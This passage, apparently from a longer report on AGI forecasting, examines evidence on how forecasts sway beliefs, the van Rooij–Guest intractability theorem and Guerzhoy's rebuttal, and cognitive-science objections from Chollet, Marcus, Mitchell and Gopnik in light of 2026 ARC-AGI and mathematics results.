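The most closely related experiments measure concern about AI's risks rather than belief in AGI forecasts. *Existential Risk Narratives About AI Do Not Distract from Its Immediate Harms* (2025), by Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, reports three survey experiments with 10,800 participants in total. Participants read headlines about AI as a catastrophic risk, about its immediate harms or about its benefits. The headlines about catastrophic risk made people more concerned about catastrophe but no less concerned about immediate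 harms. This counts against the claim, made by Bareis, Belsunces Gonçalves and the AI Now Institute, that talk of extinction draws attention away from present problems. However, the experiments tested only public concern, and politicians may still have less time for other issues.

*Beliefs about Bots* (2025) covers an experiment with German tax advisers. The researchers gave some of them information about AI, measured the change in their beliefs about four occupations, and estimated how the new beliefs affected their employment plans and financial expectations. The study concerns the automation of particular jobs, so its results can't be converted into AGI dates, but its design would suit the sociology of expectations:

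effect on plans = change in belief × effect of belief on plans

Suppose that reading a company leader's forecast added six percentage points to the probability investors gave, on average, to AGI arriving by 2030, and that each point raised their planned spending on AI by 0.5%. The forecast would then raise planned spending by 3%. If either effect were zero, the forecast would not raise spending by changing investors' beliefs about when AGI will arrive.

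Repeated surveys can show that opinion changed but not why. For example, the share of US adults who expected AI to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030 rose five points between August and late September 2026. If half of each sample answered that question, sampling error would account for only about two points. OpenAI had announced its "AGI era" and published its Millennium Prize solution earlier in September. People may have responded to the slogan, the mathematics or something else, and the survey had no comparison group of people who had missed the news.

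Forecasters sometimes report that other people influenced their forecasts. According to the AI Futures Project, Lifland's AGI median moved from 2038 to 2035 in mid-2024, he thinks partly because he had spent time around people with shorter timelines. Influence can also lengthen timelines. In August 2026, Kokotajlo thought the evidence on coding speed-up suggested a doubling time of about 3.6 months, but he used five months, partly out of deference to Lifland and Ryan Greenblatt, according to Lifland and colleagues. Given his other inputs, the longer doubling time moves full coding automation about six months later. These are two people's accounts of their own reasoning, so they show that experts influence one another but not how much they usually do.

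Delphi studies could provide better evidence. In a Delphi study, experts answer anonymously, see a summary of the group's answers and then answer again. Sarma and colleagues cite a review of 13 such studies from 2014 to 2024 on the future of AI. Anonymity removes the influence of famous names, so the method can show how people respond to a group's opinion. But a standard Delphi study has no control group, and experts who come to agree may have moved towards the same mistake.

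Researchers could test the effect of these forecasts directly, without much difficulty, by randomly assigning people to read a company leader's forecast, a sceptic's reply or an unrelated article. They would ask each person when AGI will arrive three times: before the reading, immediately afterwards and a month later. Each group would need about 1,500 people to give an 80% chance of detecting a five-percentage-point change in the share who expect AGI by 2030.

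## The argument that learning human-level cognition is computationally intractable

Six researchers in cognitive science, computer science, neuroscience and philosophy claim to have proved mathematically that nobody can build a human-like mind by training a machine on human behaviour, at least with a realistic amount of time and data. If their paper, *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* (van Rooij, Guest and colleagues, 2024), is right, scaling current methods can't lead to AGI, and nearly all the published dates for its arrival are far too early.

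The proof shows that some things are too hard to learn from examples. The dispute is over whether human behaviour is one of them.

### What makes a problem intractable

In computer science, 3-SAT is the problem of deciding whether n switches can be set so that they satisfy every rule in a list. The "3" refers to the three switches in each rule, as in "switch 3 is on, or switch 8 is off, or switch 20 is on". Checking a proposed setting is quick, but finding one that works may be slow, because there are 2^n settings and each extra switch doubles the number. The table shows how long a computer would need to try them all at 10^18 settings a second.

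| Switches | Settings | Time needed |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | 1.2 × 10^18 | 1.2 seconds |
| 80 | 1.2 × 10^24 | 14 days |
| 100 | 1.3 × 10^30 | 40,000 years |
| 120 | 1.3 × 10^36 | 42 billion years |

A computer a thousand times faster could handle only about ten more switches in the same time. By contrast, a method that needed n³ steps would take fewer than two million for 120 switches. A problem is tractable if some method solves every case in a number of steps that grows no faster than a fixed power of n, such as n³, and intractable otherwise.

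Problems whose solutions are quick to check, like 3-SAT, form a class called NP. A problem is NP-hard if it is at least as hard as everything in that class, so an efficient method for one NP-hard problem could be used to solve every problem in NP efficiently. Most computer scientists believe that no such method exists, but nobody has proved it. Whether one exists is known as the P versus NP problem.

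Mathematicians use a reduction to show that one problem is at least as hard as another. For example, anyone who can sort a list of numbers can also find the largest, so sorting is at least as hard as finding the largest. Likewise, if an efficient learning method could be used to solve an NP-hard problem efficiently, learning is at least as hard as that problem.

### The engineer's task

Van Rooij and colleagues imagine an engineer, Dr. Ingenia, who works under ideal conditions. Her data contain no errors, and she can use any machine-learning method, including ones nobody has invented yet. They also grant that human thought is a form of computation, so a program that behaves like a person exists. They ask whether Dr. Ingenia can find that program.

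They describe every situation s as a string of n bits and every behaviour as a string of m bits. B is the set of all possible behaviours, and B_s is the smaller set that a human might show in situation s. Dr. Ingenia gets two things: a way of drawing sample pairs of situation and behaviour from a distribution D, and a limit K on the length of the program. The task, which the authors call AI-by-Learning, is to find a program A within that limit that satisfies

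P(A(s) is in B_s) ≥ |B_s| ÷ |B| + ε(n)

The first term on the right is the success rate of random guessing, and ε(n) is the margin by which the program must beat it. Dr. Ingenia needs to succeed only with a probability of at least δ(n). Both ε and δ can be tiny, as long as they shrink no faster than 1/n^d for some fixed d.

Suppose that there are 1,024 possible behaviours and a human might show 8 of them. Guessing succeeds 0.78% of the time. If n is 100 and d is 2, a program must beat guessing by one in 10,000, so a success rate of 0.79% is enough. Dr. Ingenia needs to find such a program in only one attempt out of 10,000. This bar is deliberately low. If even this is intractable, making a convincing copy of a human mind from the same data must be at least as hard.

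### How the proof works

The proof starts from a problem called Perfect-vs-Chance. The input is a set of samples, each consisting of a string of n bits and a final bit. The task is to decide whether some efficient program of at most k bits predicts the final bit perfectly, or whether no program of that length does noticeably better than a coin toss. One of the two is guaranteed to be true.

It is hard to tell whether a program could predict the samples perfectly or do no better than guessing, because the samples can look like coin tosses in both cases until someone finds the program. Trying every program of up to 100 bits would mean testing about 2.5 × 10^30 programs. The computer scientist Shuichi Hirahara proved in 2022 that the problem is NP-hard, so no method can solve it efficiently if, as is widely believed, NP-hard problems have no efficient solution.

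Now suppose that Dr. Ingenia has an efficient learning method that solves AI-by-Learning. Anyone could use it on Perfect-vs-Chance:

1. Treat each string as a situation and the final bit as the behaviour, set K equal to k, and run the learning method.
2. Test the resulting program on fresh samples and record how often it is right.
3. Repeat both steps many times and keep the best program.
4. If that program clearly beats a coin toss, answer "perfect". Otherwise answer "chance".

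Even a weak learning method would be enough to solve an NP-hard problem efficiently. Suppose the method succeeds in only one run out of 100, and then produces a program that is right 51% of the time. A procedure that ran it 500 times and used 200,000 test samples for each run would give the wrong answer less than 1% of the time. If NP-hard problems can't be solved efficiently, the learning method can't exist. The authors call this result the Ingenia Theorem.

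The procedure uses random samples and can occasionally be wrong, so the proof has to assume that NP-hard problems have no efficient method of this kind either. This assumption, written NP ⊄ BPP, implies that P and NP are different, and it is also unproved. Van Rooij and colleagues therefore go slightly too far when they describe "NP-hard" as "provably infeasible", but the fault is minor because most experts accept the assumption.

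### From the theorem to "decoys"

The authors draw much broader conclusions from the theorem. They write that any AI made in the next few decades is astronomically unlikely to resemble a human mind, or even one coherent part of it, such as the capacity for language. They call present systems "decoys" that seem human in casual use but fail rigorous tests. They argue that building the parts separately would not help, because an efficient way to make the parts and join them would be an efficient way to make the whole.

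Much of this is a warning to other cognitive scientists, some of whom use language models as theories of the mind or as substitutes for human participants in experiments. In *Combining Psychology with Artificial Intelligence*, van Rooij and Guest add that a tide table predicts the tides without explaining them. That is a good reason not to treat a language model as an explanation of human thought, whether or not the theorem has any bearing on AGI.

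The intractability argument is aimed at people who call AGI inevitable. Its proponents say that calling a search bound to succeed requires an efficient method that provably finds the target if it exists, and the theorem rules out such a method. But most of the forecasters in earlier sections don't claim certainty. Shane Legg long put the chance of minimal AGI by 2028 at 50%, and in November 2026 he provisionally raised it to 65%. He didn't need a proof that anyone will build it to make that estimate. Problems that are intractable in general can also have good solutions in practice, as when delivery companies plan good routes every day although finding the best route is NP-hard.

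The authors made even stronger claims in public. One site ran the paper's press release under the headline *Team claims human-level AI is impossible — ever*. The headline omits the paper's time limit of a few decades and its restriction to machine learning, but the authors had encouraged it. In the release, van Rooij called the pursuit of AGI "a fool's errand", and Guest said there would never be enough computing power to reach it through machine learning. In their later article, the two wrote that the sun would die out first. None of these statements mentions that the theorem depends on an unproved assumption.

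### Human behaviour is a special case

Michael Guerzhoy of the University of Toronto published the main objection within two months, in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible* (2024). Guerzhoy points out that the letter D has two meanings in the argument. In the description of Dr. Ingenia's task, D is the distribution of human behaviour, but in the proof it can be any distribution that a computer can sample efficiently.

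The difference matters at the first step of the reduction, which feeds samples from Perfect-vs-Chance into the learning method. A method that works on human behaviour might fail completely on those samples. It would then not solve Perfect-vs-Chance, and there would be no contradiction. Van Rooij and colleagues themselves say that Perfect-vs-Chance has "no special connection to human cognition".

The proof shows, on the usual assumption, that no efficient method can learn every distribution that a short program could fit. Guerzhoy notes that computer scientists have known since the 1980s that some simple rules are too hard to learn from examples. Cryptographic functions are one example, since their designers try to make the output look random to anyone without the key.

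Human behaviour has far more structure. A record of people's chess moves follows the rules of chess, for instance, and the pictures people see contain edges, surfaces and objects. A learning method can use these patterns.

3-SAT, the problem of setting switches to satisfy a list of rules that each mention three of them, is NP-hard. If every rule mentions only two switches, a computer can solve the problem quickly however many switches there are. A proof that 3-SAT is NP-hard therefore doesn't show that any particular list of rules is difficult. To reach their conclusion about AGI, van Rooij and colleagues would have to show that human behaviour is one of the hard cases.

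They could reply that human thought is unusually general. They stress in the paper that people can apply any belief to any new problem, and that a person with pen and paper can in principle carry out any computation. If so, human behaviour might include the hard distributions.

Guerzhoy finds several problems with this reply. People have limited working memory, so they write down intermediate steps when they carry out a long calculation. Learning becomes easier if the training data include those steps. Without them, the task may become impossible for reasons that have little to do with intelligence, just as nobody could learn to predict messages that a person encrypts with a secret random key. People may also use only known procedures and close variants of them, many of which already exist as computer code that a machine could learn from.

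The generality of human cognition also counts against the intractability argument. If a person can carry out an unfamiliar procedure because someone has written it down, the instructions are part of the situation, so an AI would need to learn the single skill of following instructions rather than every procedure separately. And a person who saw samples from a cryptographic function could only guess the next output, so a human-level AI would not need to do better than guessing.

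The journal that published the original paper also published Guerzhoy's objection, in 2026. Van Rooij and colleagues do not appear to have published a detailed reply, and van Rooij and Guest's later article repeats the theorem without discussing the objection. The proof covers only distributions that a computer can sample efficiently, and Guerzhoy cites a social media post in which van Rooij treats this restriction as significant. The restriction doesn't answer the objection, because a computer can efficiently sample many kinds of behavior that no human would produce, such as printing encrypted nonsense.

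Guerzhoy doesn't claim to have proved that human behaviour is learnable. A valid proof that it isn't would need a precise mathematical definition of "human-like" and would have to show that the parts of human behaviour that are hard to learn matter. It would probably also have to account for inductive bias, the tendency of a learning method to find some patterns more easily than others. For example, some kinds of neural network learn from photographs especially well because their design suits natural images. Perhaps no design suits human thought as well, but nobody has shown that.

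### Tasks that machines already learn

Guerzhoy's simplest test is to replace "human behaviour" in the proof with "labels for photographs". ImageNet is a large collection of labelled photographs, and neural networks learned to classify them well in 2012. Yet the proof requires only that a computer can sample D efficiently, so every step would still hold and lead to the conclusion that learning ImageNet is intractable. The proof would also rule out learning to tell dark images from bright ones, which is trivial, so it shows little about AGI.

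Van Rooij and colleagues conclude that existing systems fail to meet even the theorem's standard. Because that standard is so low, the conclusion is harder to reconcile with experience. Suppose a reply to a question consists of 20 characters, each a letter or a space. There are about 4 × 10^28 such strings, so even if a billion of them were sensible replies, random typing would produce one only about once in 4 × 10^19 attempts. A chatbot that replied sensibly to one question in a thousand would beat chance by a factor of about 4 × 10^16, and current chatbots do far better than that.

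Strictly, success on short questions can't contradict the theorem, which concerns what happens as situations get longer. The authors could predict that AI will break down once situations become complicated enough, but they don't say how complicated, and the threshold can't be derived from the theorem. *Complexity no Bar to AI*, an essay on arguments of this type, similarly objects that they ignore constant factors and the possibility of adding resources. METR's time horizons don't measure the length of a situation, but they have grown steadily, which is not what one would expect if AI were close to such a breakdown.

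The authors also say that AI will always be wrong in "exponentially many situations". An AI can be wrong that often and still perform excellently. If each situation is described by 100 bits, a program that is right 99% of the time is wrong in about 10^28 situations, and so is a person who makes a mistake 1% of the time.

The paper also says that anyone who finds an AI very human-like is "not testing it critically enough". But if every success shows only that the test was too easy, no result could count against the paper's claim that AI systems are decoys. Careful testing is still good advice, because some apparent abilities do disappear under closer examination.

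### Human-like behaviour and useful work

Van Rooij and colleagues ask whether a machine can behave like a person, while most AGI forecasts are about whether it can do a person's work. The AI Impacts survey defines high-level machine intelligence as the ability to do every task better and more cheaply than people. A system could meet that standard in mathematics by finding proofs with methods no mathematician would use, yet be a poor model of a human mind.

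In a footnote to their later article, van Rooij and Guest accept that AI may mimic people on "well-circumscribed tasks". They mean this as a small concession, but it matters for forecasts such as the AI Futures Project's, in which a superhuman AI researcher needs to be good at only one kind of work and is expected to help develop AI's other abilities. The theorem doesn't establish how many well-circumscribed tasks an AI could learn, or whether together they would be enough to automate AI research.

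Dr. Ingenia also has less information than AI companies do. The formal problem supplies only samples of human behaviour. With reinforcement learning, a model can also learn from scores for its own attempts, including mistakes that appear nowhere in the human data. The authors say their result covers every possible method, but it covers only methods that start from human samples alone. Scores would not make every hard problem easy, but because companies can use them, a proof about current AI development would have to describe a different task.

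### Evolution and children

A physical process has already produced human minds. Guerzhoy (2026), in *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism*, argues that anyone who thinks no physical process could do so efficiently must therefore believe either that P equals NP or that human language arose through an exponentially unlikely accident. Such an accident is logically possible, since only a planet where it had happened would have anyone to discuss it, but Guerzhoy thinks it would be more reasonable to doubt the usual view that P does not equal NP.

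Evolution could have achieved little by blind search. Suppose it went through 10^40 organisms, which is about 2^133. Trying every possibility would then have covered programs of no more than 133 bits, or about 17 characters of ordinary text. The human genome contains about six billion bits. Evolution must therefore have used structure in the problem. For example, a slightly better eye is already useful.

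The fact that human minds evolved doesn't refute the Ingenia Theorem, because evolution did not work by learning from samples of human behaviour. It took place over billions of years and across a whole planet, with constant feedback about which organisms survived. A sceptic can accept that minds evolved and still doubt that anyone can produce one by training a model on text.

Children are closer to Dr. Ingenia's position. They learn to speak from a limited sample of what other people say and do, and they end up far better than chance. Van Rooij and colleagues could answer that evolution has prepared a child's brain for this. That is very plausible, but it means that human behaviour is learnable with the right starting point. The theorem doesn't address whether engineers can find a good enough starting point.

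### The Exponential Time Hypothesis

The Exponential Time Hypothesis, a famous assumption about hard problems, was shown to be false in October 2026. It held that the hardest cases of 3-SAT need at least 2^(cn) steps, for some fixed c above zero. OpenAI released a refutation by its AI on 26 October. It came with a computer-checked proof, and researchers posted simpler proofs within days, as Lance Fortnow describes in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026). Anthropic published its own refutation, *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026), after an internal Claude model found the core algorithm without human input.

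The Ingenia Theorem is unaffected by this because it doesn't rely on the hypothesis. It needs only the weaker assumption that NP-hard problems have no efficient method, and P versus NP remains open. A method can be faster than 2^(cn) for every value of c and still be too slow to be practical. If 3-SAT took 2^√n steps, for example, a problem with 10,000 switches would need 2^100 steps, which would take the 40,000 years shown in the table.

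The refutation does make it harder to move from "intractable" to "astronomical". If P ≠ NP, as is usually assumed, NP-hardness rules out a running time that grows as a fixed power of n, but it doesn't show how fast the running time grows or at what size the problem becomes impractical. With 100 switches, for example, 2^√n is only 1,024 steps. The Exponential Time Hypothesis was the standard way to argue for something close to exponential growth. Without it, even a proof that human behaviour is a hard case would leave open whether a large data centre could handle situations of human complexity.

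A faster method for 3-SAT doesn't necessarily make learning faster. One can translate the search for a short program that fits the data into a 3-SAT problem, but the translation may need far more switches than the program has bits, which could cancel out the gain. The refutation is still a reason for slightly less confidence in unproved assumptions of this kind, since many published results had relied on the hypothesis. The Ingenia Theorem assumes much less than the hypothesis did, so its assumption is much safer.

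## Other objections from cognitive science to scaling

The intractability theorem fails to prove that machines can't learn human behaviour, so it doesn't end the argument about scaling. Most sceptics in cognitive science rely on experiments instead. They compare AI with adults, children and animals, identify abilities it seems to lack, and argue that more computation won't supply them. New results can strengthen or weaken these arguments, and many appeared in 2026.

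### Three kinds of scepticism

Someone who is sceptical about AGI may hold any of three views:

1. **AGI is impossible.** No machine will ever match people across most cognitive work.
2. **Current methods will not reach it.** AGI needs at least one idea that larger models, more data and more reinforcement learning won't provide. Most respondents to the 2025 AAAI survey held roughly this view.
3. **It will come later than the industry says.** Current methods may be enough, but progress will be slower or more uneven than company leaders expect.

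Anyone who thinks AGI is impossible must also accept the other two views. But doubting current methods doesn't commit anyone to a late date, because somebody might find the missing idea soon. Suppose a researcher sees a 70% chance that AGI needs a new idea. The researcher gives AGI by 2032 a 60% chance if current methods are enough and a 20% chance if they aren't. The overall chance is then

0.3 × 0.6 + 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.32

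This researcher thinks scaling will probably fail but puts the chance of AGI by 2032 at about one in three. François Chollet, Gary Marcus, Melanie Mitchell and Alison Gopnik argue mainly about current methods and differ on timing.

### Chollet: having a skill and learning one

Chollet, the creator of the ARC-AGI tests, argues that skill at a task is poor evidence of intelligence, because a developer can buy skill with enough training data. He thinks intelligence lies in how efficiently a system learns skills that nobody prepared it for. His 2019 paper *On the Measure of Intelligence* expresses this as a formula. In simplified form, for systems that reach the same level of skill, it is

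intelligence = average over tasks of [difficulty of generalising ÷ (built-in knowledge + experience)]

If two chess programs with the same built-in knowledge play equally well, but one needed ten million practice games and the other a thousand, the second is far more intelligent by this measure.

If the argument is right, larger models will improve at familiar tasks but not at new ones. Each puzzle in the original test, ARC-AGI-1, shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The solver must work out the rule that turns the first grid in each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. The results fitted the prediction for years. GPT-3 scored 0% in 2020, and the much larger GPT-4o scored about 5% in 2024. Chollet (2025), in *Benchmarking Agentic Intelligence*, still maintained that large-scale pretraining had "plateaued on true generalization". According to The Decoder's *François Chollet on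 the end of scaling*, he also thought that enthusiasm for larger models had blurred the difference between memorised skill and general intelligence.

Chollet's preferred alternative combines deep learning with program synthesis, in which a system writes and tests small programs that might explain the examples. *François Chollet on why LLMs won't scale to AGI* reports that he attributes language models' apparent progress in areas where they were weak to human annotators, who patched the faults one by one with brittle fixes.

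ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, is a set of simple games without instructions. As Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026) explain in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, an agent sees a 64×64 grid of coloured cells and a list of legal actions. It has to discover the objects, rules and even the goal by playing. The score compares how many actions the agent takes with how many people take when they are also playing for the first time, and 100% means the agent matched the human baseline on every level.

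AI has now nearly mastered all three tests. The early scores below for ARC-AGI-2 and ARC-AGI-3 come from *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) and Zeng and colleagues. The latest scores come from ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the tests.

| Test | Early score | Best score by late November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 | About 5% (GPT-4o, 2024) | 98.5% (several models) |
| ARC-AGI-2 | 24% (best competition entry, 2025) | 95.8% (GPT-6.2) |
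| ARC-AGI-3 | 0.51% (best model, March 2026) | 100% (GPT-6.2) |

AI models have also beaten each test faster than the last. ARC-AGI-1 took about five years, ARC-AGI-2 at most fifteen months, and ARC-AGI-3 little more than five months. In the spring, ARC Prize analysed 160 runs by GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 on ARC-AGI-3 and found systematic mistakes that kept both models below 1%, according to The Decoder's *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors*. GPT-5.6 Sol reached 7.78% in early July, and Claude Opus 5 reached 30.16% two weeks later. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that by September, GPT-6 Astra was using fewer actions than the median human on 96% of levels.

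These scores depend heavily on the harness, the software that connects a model to the test. With ARC Prize's standard harness, a model carries forward only the notes it selects. A "provider adapter" also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between moves and compresses older material so the model can keep using it. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports how much the newest models' scores differ between the two setups.

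| Model | Standard harness | Highest listed score |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |

The standard harness is better for comparing different companies' models, because every model works under the same conditions. The adapter seems fairer for comparing AI with people, since people remember the reasoning behind their earlier moves.

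A system can also score highly using an openly available language model on a single graphics card. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes one that runs without internet access and scored 75.56% on the public leaderboard of the ARC-AGI-3 competition. Without any training on the test games, its agents tried short runs of actions and kept files of the rules they had confirmed and the guesses they had ruled out.

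The results refute the claim that systems built on language models can't adapt to new problems. They fit Chollet's narrower claim about pretraining better, because the progress came after companies added reinforcement learning and long reasoning at answer time. His preference for program synthesis also looks sound. Zeng and colleagues had models write each game's rules as a program, test the program against what happened, and plan with it. Using Claude Opus 4.8 and Fable 5, they scored about 99% on the public games. GPT-5.6 Sol had scored 13.33% on those games without this help. Chollet seems to have underestimated how well a language model could write the programs.

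In 2025 he shortened his estimate for AGI from about ten years to about five, or roughly 2030. After Astra's results he said that progress was twice as fast as he had predicted and moved his date earlier again, according to Pixel Magazine's *GPT-6 Astra baralha benchmarks, mas acelera previsão de AGI* (2026). His forecast is now close to those of the company leaders, although he is one of the best-known critics of scaling.

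ARC Prize plans to release ARC-AGI-4 in early 2027 to test what it calls the "invention gap", the ability to create new ideas rather than apply known ones. The foundation defines AGI as the ability to learn any skill a person can, as efficiently as a person can, and it designs each test to find what AI still lacks, though critics may see this as moving the goalposts. A greater concern is that ordinary people could solve the earlier tests, but few people ever have an important new idea. If most people failed ARC-AGI-4 too, an AI's failure would not show that it lacked ordinary human intelligence.

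### Marcus: abstraction and world models

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and emeritus professor at New York University, has argued since the 1990s that neural networks do well on cases similar to their training examples but are poor at learning rules that apply to every case. In an early demonstration, he trained a network to copy even numbers written in binary, which all end in 0. When he gave it the odd number 1111, it tended to answer 1110, because the part of the network that produced the last digit had only been trained to produce 0. A person who saw the same examples would probably copy the number correctly.

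Infants seem to learn abstract rules from very little experience. In a 1999 study, Marcus and colleagues played seven-month-olds two minutes of invented three-syllable sentences with a fixed pattern, such as "ga ti ga". The infants then heard sentences made of new syllables, and 15 of the 16 in the first experiment listened longer to those that broke the pattern, such as "wo fe fe". None of these syllables had appeared in the training sentences, so the infants must have learned something more general than which sounds go together.

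Marcus concludes that reliable intelligence needs symbols, such as the variables in algebra, which can stand for anything. He thinks it also needs a world model, an internal record of what exists and how it changes. He predicts that a system without these will invent facts and fail when someone changes an unimportant detail. In 2024, researchers at Apple added irrelevant remarks to school mathematics problems, such as that five of the kiwis someone had picked were smaller than average. Language models often subtracted the small kiwis, and accuracy on the altered problems fell by as much as 65%.

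Those were 2024 models, and defenders of scaling usually reply that later ones no longer make such mistakes. The games Astra played provide better evidence on world models. ARC Prize found that Astra turned unfamiliar games into compact sets of logical rules and invented its own shorthand to track the state of play. In one game it recorded the level, the direction a hub was facing and the lengths of several mechanisms, then worked out which controls would change them.

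Marcus (2026), in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, calls this "extraordinarily vindicating". He has a point, because a leading system gets some of its best results with symbolic models of the kind he has recommended for years. But he also argued that the industry's approach would not produce them. If Astra learned to build these models through ordinary training, the result supports his view of what intelligence needs but weakens his case against scaling. If OpenAI designed special symbolic machinery, the result supports both. OpenAI has not published enough for outsiders to know which happened, as Marcus complains.

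A small experiment supports combining neural and symbolic methods. In *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*, Case and Danger (2026) built a program with no neural network that scored 13.33% on the public ARC-AGI-2 puzzles for $0.000035 per puzzle. When they combined it with the previous year's best neural system, the pair scored 31.53% on the competition leaderboard, higher than either alone. That is still far below the best language model's 95.8%, so the experiment shows that symbolic methods can be very cheap, but not that language models need them.

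Marcus thinks the key question is how robust Astra's ability is. He expects it to perform best where someone can check the answer and to have problems with open-ended tasks in the real world. In *Elon Musk is on a prediction rampage* (Marcus, 2026), published the day before his comments on Astra, he lists not making things up among the many things that smart people can usually do but that are still difficult for machines.

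He repeated the complaint in December at the GITEX technology summit in Dubai, saying that current systems lack reliability and deep understanding. His "number one" prediction was that AGI will not arrive in 2027, according to Anadolu Ajansı's *NYU profesöründen "2027'de yapay genel zekaya ulaşılamayacak" öngörüsü*. He also blamed venture capital for narrowing AI research to language models over the past five years, and suggested that a market crash could help by encouraging other approaches.

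The forecast conflicts with Shane Legg's 65% chance of minimal AGI before 2028, but it agrees with the median on Metaculus and with most expert surveys, so it will do little to support Marcus's theory if it comes true. If someone who accepts the theory gives the forecast a 99% chance, and someone who expects scaling to produce AGI in the early 2030s gives it 90%, a year without AGI would favour the theory by a ratio of only 1.1 to 1, but AGI in 2027 would favour the scaling view by 10 to 1.

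### Mitchell: what a high score shows

Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, argues that researchers lack good methods for measuring machine cognition. She considers AI a kind of "alien intelligence" that doesn't work as human minds do, so a test score that would be good evidence of understanding in a person may not be in a machine. Psychologists who study babies and animals face the same difficulty. In Quanta Magazine's *Are We Thinking Correctly About AI Intelligence?* (2026), she discusses how AI researchers could adapt psychologists' methods and proposes six principles for better tests.

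She illustrates the danger with Clever Hans, a horse that answered arithmetic questions in the early 1900s by tapping a hoof. The psychologist Oskar Pfungst found that Hans was right 89% of the time when the questioner knew the answer, but only 6% of the time when the questioner didn't. Hans had been watching for tiny movements that people made when the count reached the right number.

Experiments with babies need similar controls. In 2007, researchers showed infants a toy climbing a hill, with a second toy helping it up and a third pushing it down. They reported that infants preferred the helper, and took this as an early sign of moral judgement. A second group noticed that the climber bounced at the top of the hill but never at the bottom. When they made it bounce at the bottom instead, infants chose the toy that had pushed it down. A later trial in 37 laboratories found no preference for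 the helper.

AI can also take shortcuts. Suppose a set of puzzles is meant to test the idea of "top", but the top shape is red in every example. A model that always copies the red shape will score 100% without using the idea, and a single puzzle with a blue shape at the top would expose the shortcut. Mitchell and colleagues designed ConceptARC to catch such shortcuts by testing each of 16 simple concepts with many different puzzles. In 2023 people solved 91% of the puzzles and GPT-4 solved 33%. Two years later OpenAI's o3 matched people's accuracy when it received the puzzles as text, but the rules it gave for solving them relied on accidental features more often than people's rules did.

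A missing control can also make AI look worse than it is. An animal may fail a test because it isn't hungry or can't see the apparatus. OpenAI made a similar complaint about ARC-AGI-3 in July 2026. GPT-5.6 Sol had solved the cycle double cover conjecture, a long-standing problem in mathematics, but did badly at the benchmark's games. Keeping the model's earlier reasoning and compressing long histories tripled its score, according to OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). The model completed all six levels of one game in which no leading model on the official leaderboard had passed the first. OpenAI had an obvious interest in a higher score, but ARC Prize's own results with provider adapters later supported the complaint.

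Mitchell's argument is about how to interpret test results. It doesn't imply any particular score or a date for AGI, so a good score can't refute it. It has less force when a result can't be produced by a shortcut. If a computer has checked every step of a mathematical proof, the theorem is true even if a model found the proof in a very inhuman way. Her argument matters more for predicting what a model will do on a different task.

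Mitchell also said in March 2026 that dealing with novelty requires world models and analogy, and that she didn't think language models had that capacity yet (Riley (2026), in *Reflections on AI from Melanie Mitchell, thinking human*). Astra's behaviour six months later counts against this, at least in simple games. She was agnostic about whether intelligence needs a body, but thought having one makes learning more efficient.

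In the same interview she said that people's generality comes more from living among other people than from their individual intelligence. If so, comparing one model with one person could understate what people can do, because a human expert can ask colleagues, or what AI can do, because a company can run thousands of agents that share their results.

### Gopnik and colleagues: transmitting knowledge or discovering it

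Alison Gopnik, a developmental psychologist at the University of California, Berkeley, thinks the debate about AGI rests on a misunderstanding of what large models are. In *Science* in 2025, she, Henry Farrell, the statistician Cosma Shalizi and the sociologist James Evans described them instead as cultural and social technologies, like writing, print, markets and bureaucracies. All of these let people use knowledge that others have collected. Gopnik has compared asking whether a language model is intelligent with asking whether a university library is.

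Their argument depends on the difference between passing on knowledge and discovering it. A model trained on what people have written can summarise, translate and recombine it. They argue that to discover something nobody has recorded, an agent has to act on the world, notice when the result is surprising and change its mind. Children do this constantly. In one of Gopnik's best-known experiments, they put blocks on a box that lights up for some blocks or combinations, and work out the rule by playing.

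This suggests that models will imitate well and innovate badly. Eunice Yiu, Eliza Kosoy and Gopnik tested the idea by giving children, adults and models problems such as drawing a circle without a compass. For that problem, the choices were a ruler (which people associate with compasses), a teapot with a round base, and a stove. Across the problems, children aged three to seven chose the useful object about 85% of the time, adults about 96% and GPT-4 about 76%. The models did relatively better when asked only which objects belonged together.

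However, GPT-4 dates from 2023 and was only nine points behind the children, which is a small gap if the two are supposed to be fundamentally different kinds of thing. ARC-AGI-3 is a harder version of the test with the box that lights up, because the agent also has to discover its goal. Astra usually did this in fewer actions than people. A technology that only transmits knowledge should not be able to do that, because the rules of those games weren't in Astra's training data.

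The mathematical results of 2026 are a harder problem for the theory, because no library contained the proofs. OpenAI's AI produced the solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, and in November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, proved the Riemann hypothesis with Claude. Williams (2026) notes in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct* that others have independently verified that proof. A defender of the theory can reply that people chose the problems and invented most of the mathematics involved, but most human mathematicians who prove a famous conjecture also work on a problem that others chose, using mathematics that others mostly invented.

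The theory is easier to defend in the experimental sciences. A mathematician can reach a new truth by reasoning alone, but nobody can work out the side effects of a new drug without giving it to someone. That knowledge isn't in any text, so an AI would have to plan experiments, wait for the results and notice when they were strange. Research on AI itself lies in between, since the experiments run on computers. Epoch AI tested this kind of work with a new evaluation, InnovationEval, and *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen, 2026) gives the early answer as "No".

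Large models could be a cultural technology and still make discoveries. A research laboratory is a social institution that depends on knowledge from elsewhere, but it still makes discoveries. Gopnik and colleagues are probably right that the models owe most of their abilities to human culture, but that doesn't limit what the models can add to it.

### What the 2026 results leave standing

Not all of the sceptics' predictions have failed. In the table, "AI" means systems built on large language models.

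| Prediction | Position in December 2026 |
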